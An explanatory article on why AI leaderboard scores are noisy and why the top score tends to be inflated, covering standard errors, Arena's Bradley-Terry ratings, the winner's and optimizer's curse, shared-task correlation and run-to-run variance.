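# How leaderboard selection rewards high-variance AI models and inflates frontier scores

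## What does a leaderboard score measure, and why is it noisy?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their results on a common test. Developers cite a first place when they release a model, and many readers take the top score as a sign of how far the technology has come. Each score is an estimate based on a limited set of tasks or human votes, and the same model would have scored somewhat higher or lower with a different set. The ranking therefore rewards good luck as well as ability.

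### Benchmarks, entries and frontier scores

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the results. SWE-bench Verified, which the SWE-bench team made with OpenAI, has 500 programming tasks, each a real bug report or request from one of 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model must change the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. Human annotators checked beforehand that the descriptions were clear and the tasks solvable. Each task is pass or fail, and the score is the percentage solved.

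Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. As *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes, a visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can vote on reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. By 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard was based on 9,241,799 votes about 427 models (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

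Each leaderboard entry is a model together with the settings, tools and scaffold it ran with. The scaffold is the program that gives the model its task and carries out its commands. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks in a bare scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in Codex and 76.2% in Factory. For this reason, the SWE-bench team keeps two views of its own leaderboard. One admits any system, including those that make several attempts and review them, and the other runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. The task list can also differ between evaluators. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 tasks and notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

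The frontier score is the highest score reported on a benchmark to date. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose quickly in 2026. In late February, two of the 173 entries on the official board were tied for first at 79.2%, according to a snapshot in *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026). By 1 September, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

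People outside the laboratories act on leaderboard scores. Xu and colleagues note that companies use rankings to choose models, researchers use them to claim a new state of the art, and funding bodies use them to judge progress. Forecasters use them too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking and forecasting coding ability as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI. The research institute Epoch AI measures how long each model leads its combined index of capabilities. GPT-4 led for roughly a year from March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Governments have also started to run such comparisons. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that scores leading models on data their developers cannot see,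 according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hidden data keeps the test questions out of the training material, but the scores are as noisy as those from a public set of the same size.

### True score and observed score

An entry that solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has an observed score of 80%, which is its score on the tasks and runs used. Its true score is the average it would get over unlimited tasks and runs of the same kind. Noise is the difference between the observed score and the true score.

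Part of the noise comes from the choice of tasks. The benchmark's makers could have chosen 500 other GitHub issues, some of which would have been easier or harder for this entry. The rest comes from the entry itself, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

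Nobody can observe a true score, so its definition needs justification. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and takes the average score over that population as the quantity of interest. NIST's *New Report* (2026) calls this quantity generalized accuracy and separates it from benchmark accuracy, the performance on the fixed list of questions. The noise from task choice matters to anyone who cares about more than these 500 issues, and almost everyone does. A firm that buys a coding model, for example, wants it to work on the firm's own code, so for that firm the 500 issues are a sample. NIST adds that two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

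The random draw is an idealisation, because nobody chose the GitHub issues at random. Even a true score may be a poor measure of skill. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because the tasks and their solutions had leaked into training data. It also audited a group of tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct code. Such faults change what the score measures, and adding more tasks with the same faults would not average them away. More data does shrink noise, by an amount that a formula can estimate.

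### The standard error of a pass rate

The typical size of the noise is the standard error. For pass/fail tasks a few lines are enough to derive it. Let $p$ be the true score as a fraction and $n$ the number of tasks, and count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The average result on one task is then $p$. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

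If the tasks are independent, their variances add, so the number of passes has variance $np(1-p)$. Turning the count into a rate means dividing by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of what remains is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Because $p$ is unknown, the evaluator uses the observed score in its place. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500} = 0.018$, or 1.8 percentage points. On 50 tasks, the standard error is 5.7 points. Some benchmarks in use are this small, including two in Xu and colleagues' study, one on airline customer service and one on following instructions.

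Miller also recommends reporting a 95% confidence interval, which is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score. For the entry at 80%, the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5% on 500 tasks and from about 69% to 91% on 50. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

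The standard error also depends on the score itself. With 500 tasks, it is largest at a score of 50%, where it is 2.2 points, and shrinks towards either end of the scale, falling below 0.8 at 97%. But scores at the top of a nearly solved benchmark are also closer together. The first three entries on the Vals AI table solved 485, 482 and 481 of 500 tasks. The variances add again when two independent scores are compared, so Claude Opus 5's lead of three tasks, or 0.6 points, over DeepSeek V4 Pro has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because both entries faced the same tasks and models tend to fail the same ones, but three tasks is still weak evidence that one is better. The gap between GPT 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent and in Codex is 6.2 points, with a standard error of roughly 2.5, and chance would not often produce a gap that large.

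All this assumes that tasks are independent, and in many benchmarks they are not. Some reading tests ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage gets several of them wrong together. Miller recomputed the standard errors of Anthropic models to account for such groups. On DROP, a reading test, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. It was 1.88 times on MGSM, where the same mathematics questions recur in different languages, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. SWE-bench Verified draws all its tasks from 12 projects, so some dependence is likely there too. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. For pass/fail benchmarks, the figure of 1.8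 points above is best treated as a low estimate.

### How Arena turns votes into a score

Votes need an extra step, because a win against a strong opponent should count for more than a win against a weak one. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model $i$ a single number, its strength $\xi_i$, and the difference between two strengths sets the chance of winning a vote:

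$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}.$$

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning a vote. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula depends only on differences in strength, so an Arena score of 1,527 means nothing without another score to compare it with. The four-digit scores come from multiplying the strengths by $400/\ln 10$, about 174, and adding a constant, which gives a scale that chess ratings made popular. On this scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and the seven-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon corresponds to 51%.

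The true score here is what an entry would reach with unlimited votes of the same kind, from the same mix of visitors and prompts. A rough standard error follows from the pass-rate formula. Take a model that has received $N$ votes against opponents of equal strength, leave ties aside, and treat the opponents' strengths as known. Its win rate $w$ is near one half, so the standard error of the win rate is $\sqrt{0.25/N} = 1/(2\sqrt{N})$. To get from win rate to strength, turn the Bradley-Terry formula around: the model's lead over its opponents is $\ln\big(w/(1-w)\big)$. The slope of that curve is $1/\big(w(1-w)\big)$, which equals 4 at one half. A small error in the win rate thus becomes an error four times as large in strength, or $2/\sqrt{N}$. On Arena's scale:

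$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

That is about 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6.3 at 3,000. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the board under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), though most models collect many more.

Uneven pairings make the approximation only slightly less accurate. If the opponents are all 100 points weaker or stronger, the standard error grows by about 4%, and at 200 points it grows by 17%. The formula also agrees well with the 95% margins Arena prints next to its scores. It predicts a margin of 10.4 points for an entry with 4,273 votes and 4.7 for one with 20,779 votes, and Arena printed 10 and 5. For an entry with 84,375 votes, the predicted 2.3 is slightly below the printed 3, perhaps because the opponents' strengths are also estimates.

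### Two claims about the top score

The first two of those entries, both from Google, were the top two on Arena's text board on 18 November 2026. The leader had 1,526 points from 4,273 votes. The runner-up had 1,522 points from 20,779 votes, nearly five times as many, so its standard error was less than half as large. The four-point lead was smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 5.8. A reader might distrust this first place for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

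The highest of many leaderboard scores will, on average, be above the true score of the entry that earned it, even when the noise in each score averages out to zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and the inflation is the expected gap between the two scores. Xu and colleagues claim that the winner's curse affects AI leaderboards in general.

The second claim is that an entry with a noisy score can take first place more often than its true score warrants, beating a better entry with a steadier score. Inflation, the first claim, is about the size of the winning score, and evidence for it is not evidence that the wrong entry won. If every entry on a board has the same standard error, none gains an advantage from being more variable than the rest, but the winning score will still tend to include some good luck.

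Arena's top row in November is consistent with both claims but doesn't establish either. New models start with few votes whether they are good or bad, and the top-ranked model may simply have been the best.

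## Why is the top score too high even when every single score is fair?

The winner's curse arises because good luck raises an entry's score, which makes the entry more likely to come top. Suppose two entries both have a true score of 80%, and each observed score is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low, independently of the other. Each score is unbiased, meaning right on average. But the top score is 82% unless both entries have bad luck, which happens one time in four, so it averages 81%. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) uses a similar example to show that people who choose the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed even when every estimate is unbiased.

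### A short proof

Let entry $i$ have true score $\mu_i$ and observed score $X_i$, and assume that every observed score is unbiased, so that $E[X_i] = \mu_i$. Let $w$ be the winner, the entry with the highest observed score, and $b$ the entry with the highest true score. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the general result in one line:

$$X_w - \mu_w \;\ge\; X_w - \mu_b \;\ge\; X_b - \mu_b.$$

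The first step holds because no true score exceeds $\mu_b$, and the second because no observed score exceeds $X_w$. The right-hand side averages zero because $b$ is the same entry however the scores turn out, so the left-hand side, the winner's noise, must average zero or more. The proof doesn't require independent noise, a normal distribution or equal standard errors.

Splitting the winner's noise into parts shows when the inflation is positive:

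$$X_w - \mu_w = (X_w - X_b) + (\mu_b - \mu_w) + (X_b - \mu_b).$$

The last term again averages zero. The average of $X_w - X_b$ is how far the top score exceeds the best true score on the board, on average. The average of $\mu_b - \mu_w$ is the regret, the true ability a reader loses by assuming the winner is the best entry. Neither average can be negative, and inflation is their sum. Inflation is zero only if no other entry ever scores higher than the truly best entry, which is rarely guaranteed when scores are noisy.

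Studies differ in which of these they report. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, treats three quantities as separate targets: the top score's excess over the best true score (the "global winner's curse"), its excess over the winner's own true score (the "selected winner's curse"), and regret. It finds that the best correction depends on which of them the decision-maker cares about.

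### Oil leases and the optimizer's curse

The winner's curse got its name from auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote in 1971 about sealed bids for drilling rights. A tract holds the same oil whoever wins it, but each company relies on its own experts' estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one tends to bid the most, and it has probably overestimated. More rivals make the overestimate worse.

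The bids did vary enormously. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million. Thaler considers such figures consistent with the curse but not proof that anyone bid irrationally. Evidence on profits is mixed. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau made different assumptions about prices and interest and found that the firms made money, though 12 of the 18 they studied would have earned more by bidding less.

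Thaler describes two forms of the winner's curse. The winner may pay more than the tract is worth, or may make a profit but still find the tract worth less than estimated. A leaderboard resembles the milder second form, since the winning model is useful but not as good as its score suggests. Bidders who understand the problem can protect themselves by bidding below their estimates, but leaderboards usually publish scores without a similar adjustment.

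Smith and Winkler extended the argument from auctions to decisions in general. They considered a decision-maker who compares several options, each with its own true value, and picks the one with the highest estimate. They named the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse. This version fits leaderboards better than the oil lease example does, because the models have different true scores, while the tract has only one value. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that picking the highest estimate can be the right decision even though that estimate is too high. If all entries have equal standard errors, the top entry is still the best guess at the best model, though its score needs lowering.

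### How lucky is the best of N equal entries?

How much the top score should be lowered depends first on the number of entries. In the simplest case, $N$ entries have the same true score and independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard error, so all the differences between their measured scores are due to luck.

For two entries, the larger of the two noises equals their average plus half the distance between them. Their average is zero in expectation. Their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ standard errors, and a normal variable lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations from its mean. The expected value of the larger noise is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2/\pi} = 1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56 standard errors.

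For larger $N$, the highest noise is below a value $x$ only if all $N$ noises are. With independent noise, that has probability $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one standard normal variable falls below $x$. The expected maximum is then

$$e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. A computer can evaluate this integral for any $N$. Smith and Winkler tabulated it up to ten options, in a table that Ben-Haim reprints.

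| Equal entries, $N$ | Expected inflation, in standard errors | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

If ten models would each solve 80% of an unlimited supply of tasks, and each is tested on its own random 500, the standard error of each score is 1.79 points. Under a normal approximation, the highest of the ten scores averages 1.54 standard errors above 80%, or 2.75 points. The exact figure is about 2.7, because pass counts at 80% are skewed slightly towards low scores. On average, the winner will score 82.7% and the last-placed model will fall about as far below 80%, a spread of some 5.5 points among ten equally good models.

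The winner's confidence interval doesn't correct for this selection. A single model's 95% interval lies entirely above its true score about 2.5% of the time. For the top scorer among these ten models, this happens $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or 22%, of the time.

The last column of the table is a common shortcut, and it is too high throughout: by 39% for ten entries and by 21% for 100. It is really an upper limit. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, state it for noise that is sub-Gaussian with parameter $s$, which roughly means that its extremes are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard error $s$. The standard proof starts from the fact that, for any positive $t$,

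$$e^{t E[\max \varepsilon_i]} \;\le\; E\big[e^{t \max \varepsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} E\big[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; N e^{t^2 s^2/2},$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise of entry $i$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $E[\max \varepsilon_i] \le (\ln N)/t + t s^2/2$. The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Much of the slack comes from the middle step, which replaces the largest of $N$ terms with the sum of all of them.

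An upper limit is useful because it holds whatever the true scores are and however the noise in different scores is related. Tian and colleagues applied it while choosing among 10 to 30 versions of an agent's scaffold on 48 planning tasks. A single run's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so if they ran each version once and picked the best, luck could raise the top score by as much as 5 or 6 points. Averaging four runs per version lowered the limit to between 2.5 and 3 points, below the 3.5 points they required before calling a difference real. Their calculation covers only run-to-run noise, and they used 72 other tasks to check that the improvements carried over.

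### Why the maximum grows slowly, and when it does not

Going from 10 entries to 100 adds about one standard error to the expected inflation, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.7. Extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with the largest of many random draws, explains why. The highest noise should lie near the value $x$ that one entry in $N$ exceeds, which is the solution of

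$$N \cdot P(\varepsilon > x) = 1.$$

Under a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding $x$ standard errors falls roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$. Solving for $x$ gives the shortcut $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. A more careful treatment of the tail gives

$$e_N \approx \sqrt{2\ln N} - \frac{\ln\ln N + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{2\sqrt{2\ln N}}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577.$$

For 100 entries, this comes to 2.56, close to the exact value of 2.51. Very large noise is so rare under a normal distribution that adding many more entries makes the winner only slightly luckier.

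If the noise is instead heavy-tailed, so that the chance of exceeding $x$ falls only as a power, $x^{-a}$, with $a$ greater than 1, the same equation gives a maximum proportional to $N^{1/a}$. With $a = 3$, every tenfold increase in the number of entries multiplies the expected inflation by about 2.15, however many entries the board already has. Under normal noise, going from 100 to 1,000 entries multiplies it by 1.29. With heavy-tailed noise, the top score could therefore keep rising substantially as developers submit more models of the same quality.

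Accuracy can't behave this way indefinitely, because it stops at 100%. An entry with a true score of 80% can gain at most 20 points from luck. The number of tasks imposes a tighter limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent results between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with $s = 1/(2\sqrt{n})$. On 500 tasks that is 2.2 points, so the best of 100 entries gains at most 6.8 points from luck on average. Power-law growth therefore requires scores without an upper limit, or disturbances that affect many tasks at once.

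For pass/fail tasks, the distribution of the top score can be calculated exactly. *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) does this for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. If $P_z$ is the chance that one classifier makes at most $z$ errors, the chance that at least one of $m$ equal and independent classifiers does so is $1-(1-P_z)^m$. In one example, 1,000 programs each try to predict 20 coin flips, so every program's true score is 50%. Each program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but the chance that at least one of them does is 18%.

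Their larger example has 1,000 classifiers with a true score of 90% and 3,000 test items. The best observed score averages 91.73%. It would average 91.35% with 100 classifiers and 91.96% with 5,000, so a fiftyfold increase adds only 0.6 points. Adding test items reduces the inflation substantially, from 2.94 points with 1,000 items to 0.96 with 10,000. The inflation is also smaller when true scores are higher, because the standard error shrinks near the top of the scale. With 3,000 items, it is 2.07 points at a true score of 85% and 1.24 at 95%.

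This inflation makes real improvements hard to detect. Møllersen and Holsbø add one classifier with a true score of 91.05%, about a point better than the 1,000 others. It has only a 10% chance of reaching 91.73%, the average top score among those 1,000.

### Shared tasks cancel some of the luck

The explanation so far assumes that each entry's noise is independent. But on most benchmarks every model faces the same tasks, so a test that happens to be easy raises all the scores together, and luck that helps every entry equally doesn't change which one wins. In the example with two entries, if luck were perfectly shared, both would score 82% or both would score 78%, and the top score would average 80%, with no inflation.

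Partial sharing can be worked out in a few lines. Suppose all pairs of entries have the same correlation $\rho$ between their noises, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For normal noise with standard error $s$, each entry's noise then splits into a common part and a part of its own:

$$\varepsilon_i = s\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,U_i\right).$$

Here $C$ and all the $U_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The common part is the same for everyone, so the winner of a board of equal models is the entry with the largest $U_i$. Since $C$ averages zero, the expected inflation is

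$$s\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_N.$$

A correlation of 0.36 between models reduces the inflation by 20%, and a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Møllersen and Holsbø derived the 0.36 figure from measurements of how often image-recognition models agree. In their simulation with 1,000 classifiers, it reduced the inflation by 19%, from 1.73 points to 1.40. For the ten models at 80%, the same correlation would reduce the inflation from 2.7 points to about 2.2.

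Shared luck still makes the top score uncertain. In the same simulation, the standard deviation of the top score nearly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.35 points, because the choice of test items now raises or lowers all the scores together. Run-to-run noise usually cancels much less when models are compared, since each model makes its own random choices. Models on Arena also share little luck, because only two of them answer each prompt. A lucky win for one is an unlucky loss for the other, and this negative correlation increases inflation.

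Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the advantage of shared tasks. They ran one seven-billion-parameter language model in eight configurations, which differed in how randomly the model chose words, whether the prompt contained worked examples and whether the model reasoned step by step. Each configuration answered every question in four large question sets. They did the same with small classifiers on five other problems. They treated each candidate's score on the full set as its true score. They then drew small tests from the full sets, 20,000 times for each of 448 settings, and compared the winner's score on each test with its true score.

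Viakhirev and colleagues measured optimism, the amount by which the top score exceeds the best true score. In half the settings, all $N$ candidates got the same $n$ tasks. In the other half, the candidates split the same budget, so each got its own $n/N$ tasks. Optimism was a median 4.9 times as large with separate tasks. Of the 224 pairs of settings, 220 had measurements precise enough to compare, and shared tasks did better in all 220.

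On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, optimism among the eight configurations was 3.1 points when they shared 64 questions and 18.9 points when each had eight separate questions. Regret was 0.4 points with shared questions and 2.5 with separate ones, so inflation, the sum of optimism and regret, was 3.5 points with shared questions and 21.4 with separate ones. Part of the gap arises because a configuration with an eighth of the questions has a standard error $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, times as large. Much of the rest comes from luck that cancels only when all the configurations answer the same questions. However, all eight configurations used the same model, so their luck may have been more alike than that of competing models from different laboratories.

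### How bad could it be without assuming normal noise?

Viakhirev and colleagues also derived the worst case for noise of any shape, and used the proof-checking program Lean to verify every theorem. Let $V$ be the sum of the entries' noise variances. Inflation can't exceed the average of the largest noise on the board, which can't exceed $c\sqrt{V}$, where the constant $c$ depends on how the noises are related. Each constant is sharp, meaning that no smaller one would be correct for all noise of that type. Of the four constants, the ones for independent noise and for noise without negative correlations are new.

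| Relation between the entries' noises | Sharp constant $c$ | Limit for ten entries, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any | $\sqrt{(N-1)/N}$ | 3.00 |
| No two negatively correlated | $(N-1)/N$ | 2.85 |
| Independent | $\sqrt{(N-1)/(2N)}$ | 2.12 |
| Independent and identically distributed | $(N-1)/\sqrt{N(2N-1)}$ | 2.06 |

In the last column, the standard error is the square root of the average variance, so $\sqrt{V}$ equals $\sqrt{N}$ standard errors. With ten entries and normal noise, the expected inflation is 1.54 standard errors, not far below the limit for identically distributed noise. With 50 entries, the gap is wider because the limits grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$: the expected inflation is 2.25 and the limit is 4.9.

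The limit is higher for positively correlated noise than for independent noise because the second row also covers noises that have zero correlation but depend on each other in more complicated ways, and its worst case is one of these. Both worst cases are artificial. In the one for independent noise, one entry has no noise, the others make rare jumps, and the largest variance is many times the smallest. In the nine groups of candidates that Viakhirev and colleagues tested, the largest variance per task was only 1.15 to 1.81 times the smallest. The limits are therefore safe but loose. With shared tasks, they were typically 4.5 to 11.7 times the measured optimism.

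A normal approximation can also overestimate the optimism, particularly for small tests near the top of the scale. In three groups of eight candidates, all with true scores above 95% and each tested on its own eight tasks, the approximation predicted between 7.6 and 7.9 points of optimism. The measured optimism was between 2.1 and 2.4 points, because a candidate with a true score of 95% can score at most 5 points above it.

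### Inflation falls when true scores differ

In Smith and Winkler's examples, the top score is inflated most when the true scores are equal. When one entry is far ahead, it wins almost regardless of luck, so its noise averages close to zero. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives figures for three options with equal, independent normal noise and evenly spaced true values.

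| Gap between neighbours, in standard errors | Expected inflation, in standard errors | Chance that the best option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

In 2006, Smith and Winkler reported an inflation of only 0.22 for a gap of one standard error. They later withdrew this and other figures, which they attribute to an error in their simulation. The withdrawn figures closely match the amount by which the top score exceeds the best true score. That amount leaves out the regret, which is how far the top scorer's true score falls below the best true score. At a gap of one standard error, the regret makes up more than half of the inflation.

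The inflation depends more on how many entries are close to the top than on the length of the leaderboard, because entries far behind the leader have almost no chance of winning. When Møllersen and Holsbø spread the true scores of their 1,000 independent classifiers evenly between 87.5% and 90%, the average top score fell from 91.73% to 91.30%. Adding a correlation of 0.36 lowered it further, to 91.01%.

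Shared tasks reduce the inflation by a larger proportion when the models' true scores differ, because removing the luck they have in common makes the gaps between them larger relative to the remaining noise. For example, suppose three models have true scores of 77%, 80% and 83% on 500 tasks, each with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If their noise is independent, interpolating in Smith and Winkler's table gives an inflation of roughly 0.5 points. If their noise has a correlation of 0.36, the part that affects the ranking falls to about 1.4 points and the inflation falls to roughly 0.3 points. The same correlation would reduce the inflation by only a fifth if the models had equal true scores.

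## What makes one model's score more variable than another's?

Most of the calculations so far gave every entry the same standard error. In practice standard errors differ, most simply because some entries have more data. Arena's leader on 18 November had about a fifth as many votes as the runner-up, so its score was less certain, however good the model was. Benchmarks usually give every entry the same tasks, with small exceptions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says OpenAI left out 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems, but this raises the standard error by only about 2%.

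Even with equal data, some models solve a given task on every attempt, while others solve it only on some. Prompts, graders, computers and training also add variation. Whether these differences make one model's score noisier than another's depends largely on whether the tasks stay the same.

### Inconsistent models are no noisier on new tasks

Let $p_i$ be the chance that an entry solves task $i$ on one run. The average of these chances over all tasks of that kind is the true score, $p$. The variance of one pass/fail result on a randomly drawn task is $p(1-p)$, and it splits into run-to-run noise and task-sampling noise:

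$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{run-to-run}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_i}_{\text{task-sampling}}.$$

The average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is $p$ minus the average of $p_i^2$, and the variance of $p_i$ is the average of $p_i^2$ minus $p^2$, so the two add up to $p(1-p)$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this split to measure the noise in many benchmarks.

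The left-hand side depends only on the true score, so two entries with the same true score have equally noisy scores if each makes one attempt at the same number of newly drawn, independent tasks. An inconsistent entry has more run-to-run noise but less task-sampling noise, by exactly the same amount. The choice of tasks heavily affects the score of an entry that always passes some tasks and always fails others, but it makes no difference for an entry with the same chance of passing every task.

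Inconsistent answers alone therefore make a model high-variance only if the evaluator holds the tasks fixed. Otherwise, a high-variance model's score must vary more for some other reason.

When the tasks are fixed, two entries with the same average score can differ in how much they vary between runs. Suppose both average 80% on the same 500 tasks. One always solves the same 400, so it scores exactly 80% on every run. The other has an 80% chance of solving each task, so its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If each developer runs the benchmark ten times and publishes the best run, the consistent entry gains nothing and the inconsistent one gains about 2.7 points. On 500 new tasks, both scores would have a standard error of 1.8 points.

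Honest repetition has the opposite effect. If an evaluator runs each of $n$ new tasks $K$ times and averages the results, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance of } p_i + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{K}\right)}.$$

With ten runs per task, the inconsistent entry's standard error falls from 1.8 points to 0.6. The consistent entry's standard error stays at 1.8 and would fall only if more tasks were added.

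### How consistent are real models?

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Each model attempted every task 20 times in conversation with a simulated user, and a program checked whether the right records had changed.

Li and colleagues report the standard error of each model's average across tasks, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds of noise. The square of this standard error, multiplied by 507, equals the variance of $p_i$ plus a twentieth of the run-to-run variance. The two variances also add up to $p(1-p)$, and these two equations determine both. The middle columns below come from this calculation.

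| Model | Average score | Standard error of one run on new tasks | Run-to-run standard deviation on the same tasks | Tasks solved on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 2.1 points | 0.9 points | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 2.2 points | 0.8 points | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 2.2 points | 1.6 points | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 2.2 points | 1.6 points | 10.9% |

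GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average score, and their scores from a single run on new tasks would have the same variance. But run-to-run noise makes up about 15% of that variance for GPT-6 Astra and 53% for Kimi-K3, so Kimi-K3's score varies nearly twice as much when both models repeat the same 507 tasks. Publishing the best of ten runs would add about 2.5 points to Kimi-K3's score and 1.3 to GPT-6 Astra's. The simulated user's replies can also vary, so not all of this noise comes from the models.

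Two attempts per task are enough for a rougher estimate of the run-to-run variance. The chance of solving task $i$ at least once in two attempts is $2p_i - p_i^2$, which exceeds $p_i$ by $p_i(1-p_i)$. The variance is therefore the extra share of tasks that an entry solves when it gets a second attempt.

*SWE-agent* (2024), an early study of a coding scaffold, shows why this is useful. It reports six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks). The average score was 17.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which looks very stable. But GPT-4 solved 23.9% of the tasks at least once in two attempts. The 6-point gain from a second attempt implies a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.06/300}$, or 1.4 points, almost three times the observed figure. Six independent runs would score this close together only about one time in 50.

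Six run totals are too few to measure spread well. Wang recommends using the results on individual tasks instead. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate from run totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from task results.

Wang also found that temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can shift noise between task-sampling noise and run-to-run noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, task-sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run-to-run noise was larger at 0.8, but the total was about the same. When two models were compared on the same questions, run-to-run noise was usually larger because much of the task-sampling noise cancels. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the task-sampling standard error of the difference was typically less than half the run-to-run one.

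### Measurements from repeated runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest experiment on coding agents. It combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The run-to-run standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A combination's best run beat its worst by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. With the median standard deviation, the best of ten runs should score about 2.3 points above the average, which is as large as many improvements that papers report from a single run.

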